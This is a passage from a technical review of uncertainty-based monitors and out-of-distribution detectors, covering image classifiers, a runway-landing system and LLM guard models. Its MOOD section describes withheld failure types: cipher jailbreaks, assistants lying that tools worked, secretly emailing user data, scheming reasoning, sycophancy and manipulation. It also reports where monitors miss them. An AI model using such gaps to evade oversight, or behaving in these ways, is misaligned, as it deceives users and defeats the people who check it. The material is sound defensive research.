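Mutual information alone is less suitable for deciding when to abstain, because a model also makes mistakes on ambiguous inputs. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) found that MSP was better than mutual information at choosing which familiar images a classifier should decline. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared 18 uncertainty methods on ImageNet. Most had an AUROC within 0.014 of an ordinary network's for predicting whether the classifier's answer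 was correct, and most were within 0.03 of one another on a measure of accuracy with abstention. A method that needs more compute may therefore add little for catching errors on familiar inputs.

*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that adding a signal of whether a question was ambiguous made uncertainty scores better at predicting language models' errors, for every model and score tested. A high uncertainty score on an ambiguous question may mean only that several answers are acceptable. Learning the signal requires a training set of questions labelled for ambiguity.

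### Disagreement about unfamiliar inputs

Researchers often test estimates of epistemic uncertainty by using them for OOD detection. As *probly* (2026) explains, inputs from a distribution the model has never seen are the prototypical case of ignorance, so the estimate should be higher for such inputs.

Epistemic uncertainty sometimes detects unfamiliar inputs better than maximum softmax probability (MSP). *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* tested networks trained on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, on images from both that dataset and CIFAR-10. Mutual information, a measure of epistemic uncertainty, was on average 3.2 times as high on the CIFAR-10 images as on the CIFAR-100 images for a deep ensemble, and 3.4 times as high for the paper's own method. It was also more informative than MSP for this task, although MSP was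 more informative for abstention. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) found that mutual information detected OOD images better than two other epistemic measures when CIFAR-10 was the familiar dataset, but reports that the ranking can depend on the type of shift.

The ImageNet results of Mucsányi and colleagues are less favourable. Their OOD inputs were photographs corrupted enough to reduce accuracy by 27%. For methods that make several predictions per image, the best OOD score was often one that didn't measure disagreement between the predictions. The best of these methods, an ensemble whose members share most of one network, did no better than an ordinary network when scored by mutual information. Mahalanobis distance did best overall, but the researchers had tuned it on the same level of corruption, and its lead disappeared at the next level.

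Evidential models output a distribution over class probabilities in a single pass. They were among the best methods in the ImageNet study at predicting correct answers, but among the worst in *probly*'s comparison of epistemic scores for OOD detection.

### Why certainty can grow while unfamiliar inputs remain

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* raises the more basic objection that low epistemic uncertainty cannot mean that an input is familiar. As a classifier receives more ID data, the posterior distribution over its parameters narrows. With unlimited data, no uncertainty about the parameters would remain, so epistemic uncertainty would vanish even for OOD inputs.

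Li and colleagues illustrated this with a Bayesian last layer. They trained a linear layer on features from an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18 to classify airplanes, dogs and trucks, and applied the Laplace approximation. As they added training data, the posterior narrowed and detection worsened until it was close to that of a layer with a single set of weights.

A classifier with one feature h and one weight w shows how more training data can lower the mutual information between the label and the weight, even for an input that remains just as far from the training data. Let the probability of the first class be 1/(1 + exp(−wh)), and let the posterior for w be a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. When h is very large, every sampled weight gives a nearly certain answer. About 97.7% of the weights are positive and choose the first class, while the others choose the second,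 so the mutual information is about 0.16 bits. With four times as much data, the standard deviation would halve. If the mean stayed at 2, only about three weights in 100,000 would be negative, and the mutual information would fall to 0.0005 bits.

The experiment shows that the benefit of a Bayesian last layer can disappear, but it doesn't show that the layer makes detection worse than ordinary training does. It also treats the network's features as fixed, so it leaves out uncertainty about which features the network should have learned. Li and colleagues plotted the MSP of the averaged predictions instead of mutual information, and this MSP mixes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.

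### Less disagreement in larger models

Averaging can also reduce disagreement. Suppose a developer builds two groups of networks, each with one network that predicts (0.9, 0.1) and one that predicts (0.1, 0.9). The mutual information within each group is 0.53 bits. But both groups' predictions average (0.5, 0.5), so comparing the averages shows no disagreement.

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, combined 24 ResNet-50 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into progressively larger groups. As the groups grew, the mutual information between them on photographs of house numbers collapsed, and its AUROC for detecting those photographs slowly fell. He suggests that a wide network may average over many internal parts in a similar way. In small networks trained on handwritten digits, greater width reduced mutual information while accuracy stayed stable, but the AUROC for detecting images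 of clothing rose slightly. Lower mutual information does not always worsen AUROC, which depends only on how inputs are ranked. However, a threshold set for a small model may raise hardly any alarms with a larger one.

*Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) identifies a mathematical contribution to this decline. When models are highly confident, the formula itself keeps the epistemic share low. Suppose four of five models give the first of two classes a probability of 1, and the fifth gives it 0.99. The predictive entropy is 0.021 bits, of which only 0.005 bits, or 22%, is mutual information, the epistemic part. That is the highest share five models can give at this predictive entropy.

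In one set of experiments, the epistemic share of uncertainty fell to about 20% for the largest image networks, even though they detected OOD inputs better. Adding ensemble members also improved detection, but it raised the epistemic share.

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) compared models of similar size that differed in their random starting point, training recipe or generation. It measured disagreement by how much combining the models' predictions reduced the average loss. In the paper's fitted trends, a tenfold increase in model size reduces this disagreement by about 17% to 37%, depending on the model family.

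They also distinguish the errors that an ensemble can reveal from those it cannot:

average member's avoidable loss = disagreement + avoidable loss of the combined prediction

Suppose the members of an ensemble have an average loss of 1.00, their combined prediction has a loss of 0.95, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of 0.80. The average avoidable loss is 0.20, but disagreement between members accounts for only 0.05 of it. The other 0.15 comes from errors that remain after combining the predictions, including errors that all the members share.

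As models grow, the avoidable error they share seems to shrink faster than their disagreement, so an ensemble of large models may reveal a larger fraction of their avoidable error. The size of that increase depends on the loss of the perfect predictor, which researchers can only estimate. For the larger public models, disagreement also ranked passages by estimated avoidable loss better than a single model's entropy did. The estimates used a larger language model in place of the truth, so any mistakes in that model affect the result.

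Disagreement was higher on specialised text, such as chess games, chemical notation and mathematical proofs, than on ordinary web text. This suggests that disagreement could help detect unfamiliar text, but the study did not test it as an OOD detector. Disagreement was also higher on harder tokens within ordinary text, so a monitor that uses it could confuse difficult text with unfamiliar text.

### Whether the two uncertainties can be separated

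The entropy formula always produces an aleatoric and an epistemic estimate, but the two may not measure different things. Mucsányi and colleagues applied the formula to 12 methods on ImageNet and found that the rank correlation between the two estimates was between 0.78 and 0.99 for every method. A correlation of 1 would mean that both estimates rank the images in the same order.

Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet, so models have less data about them. The researchers split the uncertainty another way and estimated that this effect accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. They also found that two scores, Mahalanobis distance and the uncertainty of an ordinary classifier, have a correlation of only 0.15. They therefore attribute most of the correlation to the formulas and suggest combining scores that each respond mainly to one kind of uncertainty.

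*Position* (2025), which argues for rethinking uncertainty in language-model agents, concludes that aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty cannot be separated exactly. It cites experiments in which estimates of the two performed about equally well, both at detecting OOD inputs and at predicting disagreement between human labellers. In experiments by Christensen and colleagues, aleatoric estimates often outperformed epistemic ones at OOD detection.

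Part of the overlap comes from using a finite number of models. Christensen and colleagues show that, with N models, the two estimates constrain each other when the expected entropy is at most 1/N bits. With five models and two classes, this includes inputs on which each model is at least about 97% confident. Recalibration does not fully separate the estimates either. *JUCAL* (2026) uses one parameter mainly for each kind of uncertainty, but notes that adjusting either parameter also affects the other kind.

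Some researchers add a third category, "distributional" uncertainty, which comes from a mismatch between training and test data. Zhang and colleagues, in *The Best of Both Worlds*, separate it from uncertainty about the model's parameters. Under this definition, an epistemic monitor is not meant to detect every unfamiliar input, even if it estimates parameter uncertainty perfectly.

The dispute matters less when a developer has a specific task. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* reports opposite results for abstention and OOD detection, which shows that the choice of score can matter even if the separation is imperfect. But a high epistemic estimate is weak evidence that more data would solve the problem until the developer has checked some of the flagged inputs.

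### The case for better approximations and priors

Supporters of epistemic measures can reply that these failures come from poor approximations. In the third two-model case, other networks might fit the training data equally well and still disagree about the knee film. An ensemble that lacks those networks will underestimate the uncertainty.

Some evidence supports this reply. Kirsch recovered epistemic uncertainty from large networks by extracting different sub-models from them. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that ensembles of language models lose much of their variety when they are trained with less compute. Models that shared the first half of their training and then continued separately disagreed about 63% less than fully independent models. LoRA ensembles, which train small sets of extra weights on one shared model, showed two to four times less disagreement than ensembles that continued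 full training from the same late checkpoint.

Forcing the models to disagree does not solve the problem. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues added a penalty for agreement, disagreement rose at every model size, but the individual models' loss also rose, which largely cancelled the benefit of combining them.

The reply about priors is also a reason to doubt the claim that unlimited data must remove epistemic uncertainty. Suppose a model learns a curve from exact observations everywhere between 0 and 1. Under its prior, the curve's value has a variance of 1 at every point, and the values at any two points x and x′ have a correlation of exp(−|x − x′|). At a distance d outside the observed range, the remaining variance is 1 − exp(−2d), and more observations inside the range would not reduce it. This variance is 0.86 at a distance of 1 and nearly 1 at a distance of 3.

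A different prior gives the opposite result. If the correlation between a curve's values at x and x′ is exp(−(x − x′)²/2), the possible curves are so smooth that exact observations between 0 and 1 determine them everywhere, so the variance falls to zero even far from that interval. Li and colleagues' argument therefore applies to the last layer they tested, but not to every Bayesian model.

This defence has drawbacks. Under the first prior, uncertainty outside the observed range depends only on the distance to the nearest observation, so the monitor becomes a kind of dissimilarity score, and its developer again has to guess which differences between inputs matter. The prior also doesn't help with inputs like the knee film, because epistemic uncertainty concerns only which of the known labels is right.

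### Conditions for replacing or joining the heuristic monitor

An epistemic monitor can replace the heuristic one when new inputs will still belong to the known classes, training data are scarce for some of those classes, and someone can label more examples. The rare European road sign in the earlier example meets these conditions. The developer should first check that mutual information selects more useful images to label than MSP does, since MSP needs only one network.

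The heuristic monitor should stay in place if entirely new objects or corrupted inputs are possible, because the networks in the ensemble may all give the same wrong answer. *Beyond a Single Signal* (2026) combines ensemble mutual information with other scores to detect anomalies of unknown kinds. It sets the direction and weight of each score using artificial OOD examples, so the method still depends on a guess about what unfamiliar inputs will look like. Features from a separately pretrained network are a sensible basis for the heuristic score, because they may capture differences that every network in the ensemble misses.

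With language models, the main obstacle is getting models that make different mistakes. Several guard models trained on similar examples may all miss the same new kind of attack. Separate training runs give more variety but are often too expensive. An alternative is to compare existing models of similar size, as Ravanbakhsh and colleagues did with two generations of Qwen, a family of open language models. Their measure requires access to token probabilities and compatible vocabularies.

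If the budget covers only one network, a Bayesian last layer or dropout may still help a developer choose examples to label, but the evidence for using either as the only defence against unknown shifts is weak. The developer should recalibrate the threshold after retraining or replacing the model, as with other scores.

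## Testing the monitor on failures withheld from its design

A developer can't collect examples of a shift that nobody has foreseen, but can imitate one by hiding some known failures from the people who design the monitor, then checking whether the monitor catches them. The result is only an estimate of how well the monitor would catch unforeseen failures, because somebody had already thought of the hidden ones.

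### The test procedure

1. List the known kinds of failure and group those that share a cause.
2. Withhold whole groups. Nobody may use them to choose the score, the network layer, the weights or the threshold.
3. Search the training data for examples of the withheld kinds and remove them.
4. Set the threshold on harmless ID data, so that the monitor has a fixed false positive rate such as 1%.
5. Measure recall separately for each withheld kind.
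6. Measure false alarms on several kinds of benign novelty.
7. Compare the monitor with the existing safeguards, and with random alarms, at the same false positive rate.

Withholding only some examples of each kind of shift gives little evidence of how well the monitor detects kinds that weren't used to design it. If a developer uses 500 images of fog to choose a score and tests it on 500 more, the result shows how well the monitor detects fog but gives little evidence of whether it would detect hail.

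Using the withheld data to choose between versions of a monitor also inflates the chosen version's result. Suppose 20 versions are equally good, and chance typically moves the measured recall of each by 2 percentage points. The one that scores highest will look almost 4 points better than it is. Once a developer has changed the monitor in response to a result, the failures behind that result no longer count as withheld, so the next test needs new ones.

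Each kind of failure also needs enough examples, because a monitor that catches none of 30 could still have a true recall of nearly 10% on that kind.

### Counting wrong outputs instead of unfamiliar inputs

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, by Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, argues for scoring monitors by the wrong outputs they catch, as in the earlier example of misread films. To show how this differs from scoring them by the unfamiliar inputs they flag, the researchers simulated a perfect OOD detector, which flagged every OOD image and no others. They tested it with two networks on 27 pairings of familiar and OOD images. The OOD images showed new classes, had changes such as blur or altered brightness, or contained alterations designed to fool the networks.

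When the OOD images came from new classes, the perfect detector caught less than 93% of the classifier's errors in the median test, because the classifier also mislabeled some familiar images. It caught a smaller share when the OOD images were altered versions of familiar ones, and it also rejected many images that the classifier had labeled correctly.

These percentages depend on how many OOD images the test contains. Suppose a classifier misclassifies 5% of familiar images and every image of a new class. In a test with 1,000 of each, a perfect OOD detector catches 1,000 of 1,050 errors, or 95%. If in deployment there are only ten new-class images for every 1,000 familiar ones, the same detector catches ten of 60 errors, or 17%.

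Guérin and colleagues based the warning about rankings mentioned earlier on a comparison of six real monitors. Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the features of training images, had the highest recall for errors but not for OOD images. For the other five monitors, the researchers used the threshold that gave the best balance of precision and recall. Finding that threshold requires labelled failures, so the comparison does not show how well these five would perform under unknown shifts.

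When a monitor is scored on how well it detects the classifier's errors, there is also little reason to keep misclassified training images in the reference data it treats as safe. One of the classifiers misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. When the researchers removed such images from the reference data for a simple version of Outside-the-Box, its average recall for errors rose from 0.75 to 0.77, while precision stayed at about 0.68.

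### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, 2026) scored monitors by errors in a system that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They trained the system's network on synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. Without a monitor, the network made an error on 20.2% of the test images.

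The first of three monitors checks that the aircraft's position and attitude are within the limits the system was designed for. The second measures the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges, and flags values that were extreme or absent in training. The third compares the network's features for each runway it detects with those of correct detections in training.

They report each monitor's results as shares of all images. Dividing by the numbers of wrong and correct outputs gives the following rates.

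| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Position and attitude | 23% | 20% |
| Image properties | 20% | 19% |
| Network features | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 48% | 39% |

A monitor that rejected images at random would have the same rate in both columns. The image-property monitor was therefore barely better than chance on ordinary test images, and much of the combined monitor's recall came from rejecting 41% of all images. Dario and colleagues present the three monitors as complementary because their gains are nearly additive, but conclude that the loss of availability is still too high for safety-critical use. The position monitor is also meant to keep the system within its design limits, which these rates don't measure.

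The results on corrupted images show why recall needs to be reported for each kind of shift. With the lightest added noise, the image-property monitor caught every error, but only because it rejected almost every image. With moderate frosted-glass blur, it caught 16% of the errors and rejected 22% of the correct outputs, so random alarms would have done better.

The feature monitor caught only 6% of the errors under the heaviest noise. One likely reason is that it examines the runways the network detects, so it has nothing to examine when the network misses the runway.

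### A benchmark of withheld language-model failures

A common safeguard for language models is a guard model, a classifier trained on labelled examples to judge whether a conversation is safe. Guard models are difficult to test on unforeseen failures because developers have usually trained them on a vast collection of known ones. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, by Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (May 2026), avoids this problem by training new guard models on deliberately restricted data. Its benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), is unrelated to the materials benchmark of the same name.

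The guard models' training set has 85,164 conversations, with prompts from HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations with AI assistants. A language model wrote new answers with varying degrees of harmful intent, and a second model judged how harmful they were. Seven kinds of failure appear only in the test.

Four of them involve unfamiliar prompts:

- **Jailbreaks** hide a harmful request, for example in a simple code that replaces each letter with another.
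- **Missing tools:** the assistant pretends that a tool worked. In one example, the software returns an error and the assistant tells the user that it has created a playlist.
- **Hidden tool use:** the assistant secretly takes an action such as emailing the user's data to a third party.
- **Insecure code** contains a security flaw, such as pasting a user's text directly into a database command.

In the other three, the prompts are familiar but the answers are not:

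- **Scheming:** the assistant's visible reasoning describes a hidden harmful plan.
- **Sycophancy:** the assistant flatters the user extravagantly instead of answering truthfully.
- **Controlling:** the assistant subtly steers the user towards harmful behaviour.

To check that these failures were absent from training, Feng and colleagues had a language model search samples of the training data for each one. In the sample of the guard model's training data, it flagged matches in 0.3% to 2.9% of the data for six kinds of failure and in 7.8% for controlling answers. Feng and colleagues attribute most matches to mistakes by the language model. Controlling answers are still the kind least certain to be absent from training, and the guard model caught them most often.

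The base models' pretraining data probably included descriptions of such failures. Feng and colleagues argue that models learn which behaviour counts as safe mostly in later training, so restricting the data used in that stage still gives a realistic test.

### Four detectors and one combined score

They tested four kinds of detector:

1. **An ensemble** of five guard models, which uses the highest of the five scores.
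2. **Perplexity** from a language model trained only on safe conversations. It covers the user's messages as well as the assistant's.
3. **Mahalanobis distance** from the safe training conversations, using the guard model's final-layer activations at the last token.
4. **An instruction-tuned model**, prompted to rate how well a conversation follows a set of rules or how certain it is of its judgement.

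To add a detector to the guard model, they used a weighted sum:

S_combined(x) = S_guard(x) + λ S_OOD(x)

Mahalanobis distances typically run from 50 to 100, while the guard model's scores are much smaller, so the weight λ has to bring the two to a similar scale. The researchers chose the largest λ that did not reduce recall on familiar kinds of unsafe conversation at a false positive rate of 1%. This rule needs no examples of the withheld failures. When they used perplexity and Mahalanobis distance together, they first normalised and averaged the two scores.

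In a weighted sum, a confident "safe" verdict from the guard model can cancel a warning from the detector. Suppose the weight on the distance, λ, is 0.1 and the alarm threshold is 3. A conversation with a guard score of −2 and a distance of 90 has a combined score of 7, which raises an alarm. If the guard score is −7 instead, the combined score is 2 and there is no alarm. Raising an alarm when either score is high, as suggested earlier for MSP and kNN, could catch both conversations, but would need a stricter threshold for each score.

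### What the detectors added

The table gives recall for guard models based on Gemma 2 9B, an open model with nine billion parameters. The threshold flags 1%, or about 22, of the 2,160 familiar safe conversations in the test.

| Conversations | Guard model | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
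| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of these seven | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |

The paper's headline result is a rise in average recall from 38.8% to 45.7%. That average includes the familiar unsafe conversations, which were not withheld. Over the seven withheld kinds of failure alone, recall rises from about 31% to 39%. The absolute gain is slightly larger, but the monitor still misses about three in five failures when each kind counts equally.

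The gain was also uneven, at 24 points for jailbreaks and close to zero for three other kinds of failure. If the seven kinds were a random sample of possible failures, a 95% confidence interval for the average gain would run from about zero to 16 points. They are not, so even this wide range is only a rough guide to failures nobody has thought of.

Another reason for caution about the Mahalanobis result is that Feng and colleagues tried six ways of extracting activations, and the comparison they show uses the withheld failures themselves. The method they adopted had an average recall of 44.8%, while the other five scored between 39.3% and 40.6%. These averages also include familiar unsafe conversations. If they chose the method from this comparison, 44.8% is probably somewhat too high. However, the same method also worked with five other base models, where adding Mahalanobis raised the average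 by 2.6 to 7.6 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the improvement.

The advantage also depends on the false positive rate. At 0.5%, adding both detectors raised average recall only from 33.7% to 35.5%. At 2%, recall rose from 44.1% to 50.2% with both detectors, and Mahalanobis alone reached 56.3%. (The table with these figures gives 44.8% for both detectors at a 1% rate, slightly below the headline figure.) A developer who needs a very low false positive rate because harmful conversations are rare should therefore expect a smaller benefit.

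### Where the detectors failed

Every method caught less than 20% of each kind of tool-call deception and of the insecure code. Feng and colleagues attribute perplexity's low detection rate to averaging. Flattery puts surprising words throughout an answer, but a lie about a tool call may involve only a few. For example, if five tokens in a 200-token conversation have a surprise of 6 and the rest have 1, the average is only 1.125.

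The Mahalanobis results have a different explanation. The researchers plotted the guard model's activations and found that familiar conversations lay mostly along one line, from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling answers fell along the same line, so the distance did less to improve their detection. Tool-call deception and insecure code lay farther away, and their recall improved the most in relative terms, but it started close to zero. The researchers suggest that the guard model's activations lose distinctions that did not matter in training, as in the earlier example of cats and dogs.

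The ensemble did not help with Gemma 2 9B because the five models' outputs were highly correlated. Its average recall, including familiar unsafe conversations, was 37.1%, compared with 38.8% for a single guard model. With Qwen2.5 7B, another open model, the ensemble raised average recall by 1.5 points.

The instruction-tuned model did even worse. Its ratings of how well conversations followed the rules had an average recall of 18.2% with Gemma 2 9B and zero with the other five base models. It sometimes gave safe conversations very poor ratings, so a threshold that accepted 99% of safe conversations also accepted most or all of the harmful ones. Adding its certainty ratings to the guard model raised average recall to 41.2%.

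### Harmless conversations in Swahili

To test harmless but unfamiliar inputs, Feng and colleagues used the 500 safe conversations translated into Swahili mentioned earlier. At the threshold that flags 1% of familiar safe conversations, the guard model alone flagged none of the Swahili ones. Adding perplexity raised the rate to 10.9%, adding Mahalanobis distance raised it to 98.4%, and adding both raised it to 97.8%. If 1% of harmless conversations were in Swahili, the monitor with Mahalanobis distance would raise about twice as many false alarms as its threshold was meant to allow.

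Adding 20 safe Swahili conversations to the Mahalanobis reference data cut the false alarm rate from 98.4% to 7.6%, while average recall stayed at 44.8%. The researchers conclude that developers can easily remove false alarms once they check that the inputs are harmless.

A simplified example shows how so few conversations can have such a large effect. Suppose 40,000 familiar conversations have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 along some direction in the activations, and all Swahili conversations lie at 100. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the familiar set raises the standard deviation to about 2.4, so the distance to a Swahili conversation falls from 100 standard deviations to about 41. The distance to anything else in that direction shrinks by the same factor, so a harmful conversation at 50 would be about 20 standard deviations away instead of 50.

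The unchanged recall doesn't rule out this side effect, because the withheld failures included no harmful conversations in Swahili. A better test would add the 20 safe conversations and measure recall on both safe and unsafe Swahili text.

One benign set is also weak evidence that false alarms are generally easy to repair. Swahili text is easy to recognise as a group, and 20 examples can represent it fairly well. Real users also bring new file formats, professional jargon, private slang and mixtures of languages. Each may need its own examples, and somebody has to notice the pattern and check that the conversations are harmless. Even after the repair, the false positive rate on Swahili was above 7%, compared with a target of 1%.

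Perplexity may therefore be the better first addition for a service with varied users. With Gemma 2 9B, it provided 5.0 points of the average gain on withheld failures, compared with 6.8 for Mahalanobis, and raised far fewer false alarms on Swahili. The developer would still need to repeat the test with other kinds of harmless text.

### Larger guard models and more varied training

A larger guard model is an obvious alternative to an OOD detector. Feng and colleagues report that a guard model based on Qwen2.5 1.5B with both detectors matched or outperformed a 32-billion-parameter guard model, about 20 times larger, without them. Average recall was 36.7% for the small model with the detectors and 36.0% for the large model. Excluding familiar unsafe conversations, average recall was 29.9% and 28.5%, respectively.

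Most of that lead comes from scheming conversations, of which the small combination caught 43.3% and the large guard model 24.8%. The small guard model caught 35.8% of them without detectors, so part of the lead does not come from OOD detection. The large model was much better on controlling answers, with a recall of 86.3% against 74.2%.

The comparison also gave a different result for the Gemma models. The two-billion-parameter guard model with both detectors had an average recall of 34.8%, below the 38.8% of the nine-billion-parameter guard model alone. With the largest Gemma model, adding both detectors raised the average by only 0.4 points. The researchers suspect they trained this model poorly, because they used the same training settings for every size. The results support trying a detector before moving to a much larger guard model, but they do not establish how much of an increase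 in model size a detector can generally replace.

Training on more varied failures provides a stronger baseline. The researchers trained a guard model on the original data plus six of the seven failure types and tested it on the seventh. This resembles the situation of a developer who knows about many failures and then encounters a new one. They compared this model with the combined alarms of six guard models, each trained with one additional failure type. The recall figures below are for Gemma 2 9B.

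| Withheld failure | Original guard with both detectors | Any of six guards | One guard trained on six other failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 70.0% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| Missing tools | 0.7% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.2% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.6% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Scheming | 51.4% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Sycophancy | 59.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Controlling | 89.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |
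| Average | 39.2% | 47.0% | 51.8% |

Feng and colleagues focus on the last two columns. If one broadly trained guard model caught many more failures than the six separate ones, the variety of its training data would be helping, beyond any similarity between particular failures. They find a large improvement for hidden tool use and scheming but not for most other kinds of failure, and conclude that developers should not rely on varied data alone.

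This comparison probably understates the benefit of variety, because the six separate models have an advantage in recall. Each flags 1% of familiar safe conversations, so together they may flag up to 6%, while the single model flags only 1%.

The first and last columns matter more for a developer's budget. Broader training had a higher average recall than adding both detectors for all six base models. Part of the reason is that the two kinds of tool-call deception resemble each other, so training on one provides some information about the other. Without the tool-call sets and scheming, the original guard model with detectors is slightly ahead, at 55.1% against 52.5%.

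The two approaches are compatible, but Feng and colleagues do not report adding OOD detectors to the broadly trained guard model. That experiment would show whether detectors still help once the guard model has been trained on a wider range of failures, as production guard models have been.

### Modelling only safe text

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) takes the idea further by using no harmful training examples. Its monitor, T3, learns from about 40,000 safe prompts written for AI assistants and treats text that differs greatly from them as a potential threat.

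T3 works in three steps:

1. Three pretrained models each convert a prompt into a vector.
2. For each vector, T3 computes four numbers that compare its neighbourhood with those of the safe prompts.
3. A density model or a one-class support vector machine, fitted only to safe prompts, turns the resulting 12 numbers into a score.

For example, one of the four numbers depends on how many safe prompts have neighbourhoods that contain the new prompt. Suppose the safe prompts lie at 0, 1 and 3 on a line, and each neighbourhood reaches as far as the nearest other safe prompt. A new prompt at 1.5 is in the neighbourhoods of 1 and 3, while one at 8 is in none. Two of the other numbers use distances between the prompts under test, so a prompt's score can depend on the other prompts in its batch. A developer should check that the results hold for batches that resemble real traffic, in which most prompts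 are harmless.

On six collections of toxic text and hate speech, the version with a support vector machine had an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.99. It beat every other method on five of them. Perspective API, a commercial service for detecting toxic text, did slightly better on the other one.

Ganguly and colleagues also claim up to 40 times fewer false positives than specialised safety models. On OffensEval, they report a false positive rate of 2.0% for T3 and 75.2% for what they call the best baseline, but their own table shows a lower rate, 51.7%, for Perspective API. On another set, the rates are 3.5% for T3, 61.7% for the baseline they call best and 10.7% for Perspective API, so T3's advantage over the strongest competitor there is about threefold.

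These percentages may not measure what the paper says they do. It defines them as the share of safe prompts flagged when the monitor catches 95% of harmful ones. But on AdvBench, a collection of 520 harmful requests, every method's percentage is a whole multiple of 1/520. The percentages may instead be the share of harmful prompts accepted when the monitor accepts 95% of safe ones, which is how the OOD literature defines FPR@95.

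A larger problem is that the safe and harmful texts come from different sources. The safe examples are instructions to an assistant, while many of the harmful ones are social media posts. A monitor could separate them by style and topic without detecting harm, and would then flag harmless posts too.

T3 learned from English prompts and detected harmful text about equally well in more than 14 languages. It may recognise harm in all of them, or it may flag everything that isn't in English, which the Swahili test shows is a realistic possibility. To distinguish the two, the test would need harmless text from the same sources and in the same languages.

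T3 does less well when safe and harmful prompts look alike. On XSTest, which includes safe and unsafe requests with similar wording, its AUROC was 0.68 with the density model and 0.58 with the support vector machine, while the guard model DuoGuard scored 0.84. On OR-Bench, which tests whether a safeguard rejects harmless prompts that look suspicious, T3 with the support vector machine had the highest AUROC, but a small version of Llama Guard had the lowest reported false positive rate, at 14.8% compared with 22.2% for the better version of T3.

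Ganguly and colleagues tested methods on HH-RLHF, the collection that supplied MOOD's prompts, treating the answers people preferred as safe and the ones they rejected as harmful. No method did significantly better than chance. Ganguly and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of toxic text in the preferred answers, which means the reference data already include what the monitor is supposed to flag. The labels may also contribute, since people can reject an answer for being unhelpful. By contrast, T3 had an AUROC of 0.98 on harmful requests disguised as a student's questions, with properly curated reference data.

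Ganguly and colleagues suggest combining a typicality monitor with a method that reasons about intent in borderline cases. The monitor itself takes little computation. Checking the output every 20 tokens slowed a language model server by 1.5% on 500 prompts and 6% on 5,000.

### Independent checks

Ganguly and colleagues published their peer-reviewed paper at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. MOOD is a preprint from May 2026, and no independent replication or published criticism of it seems to have appeared yet. Its code and data are public, so replication is practical.

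A useful replication would have other researchers choose the failures and keep them secret until the monitor and its threshold were fixed. It would also include several kinds of harmless unfamiliar text and a guard model trained on a wide range of known failures. A developer can run a smaller version by asking colleagues who did not build the monitor to collect the test cases.
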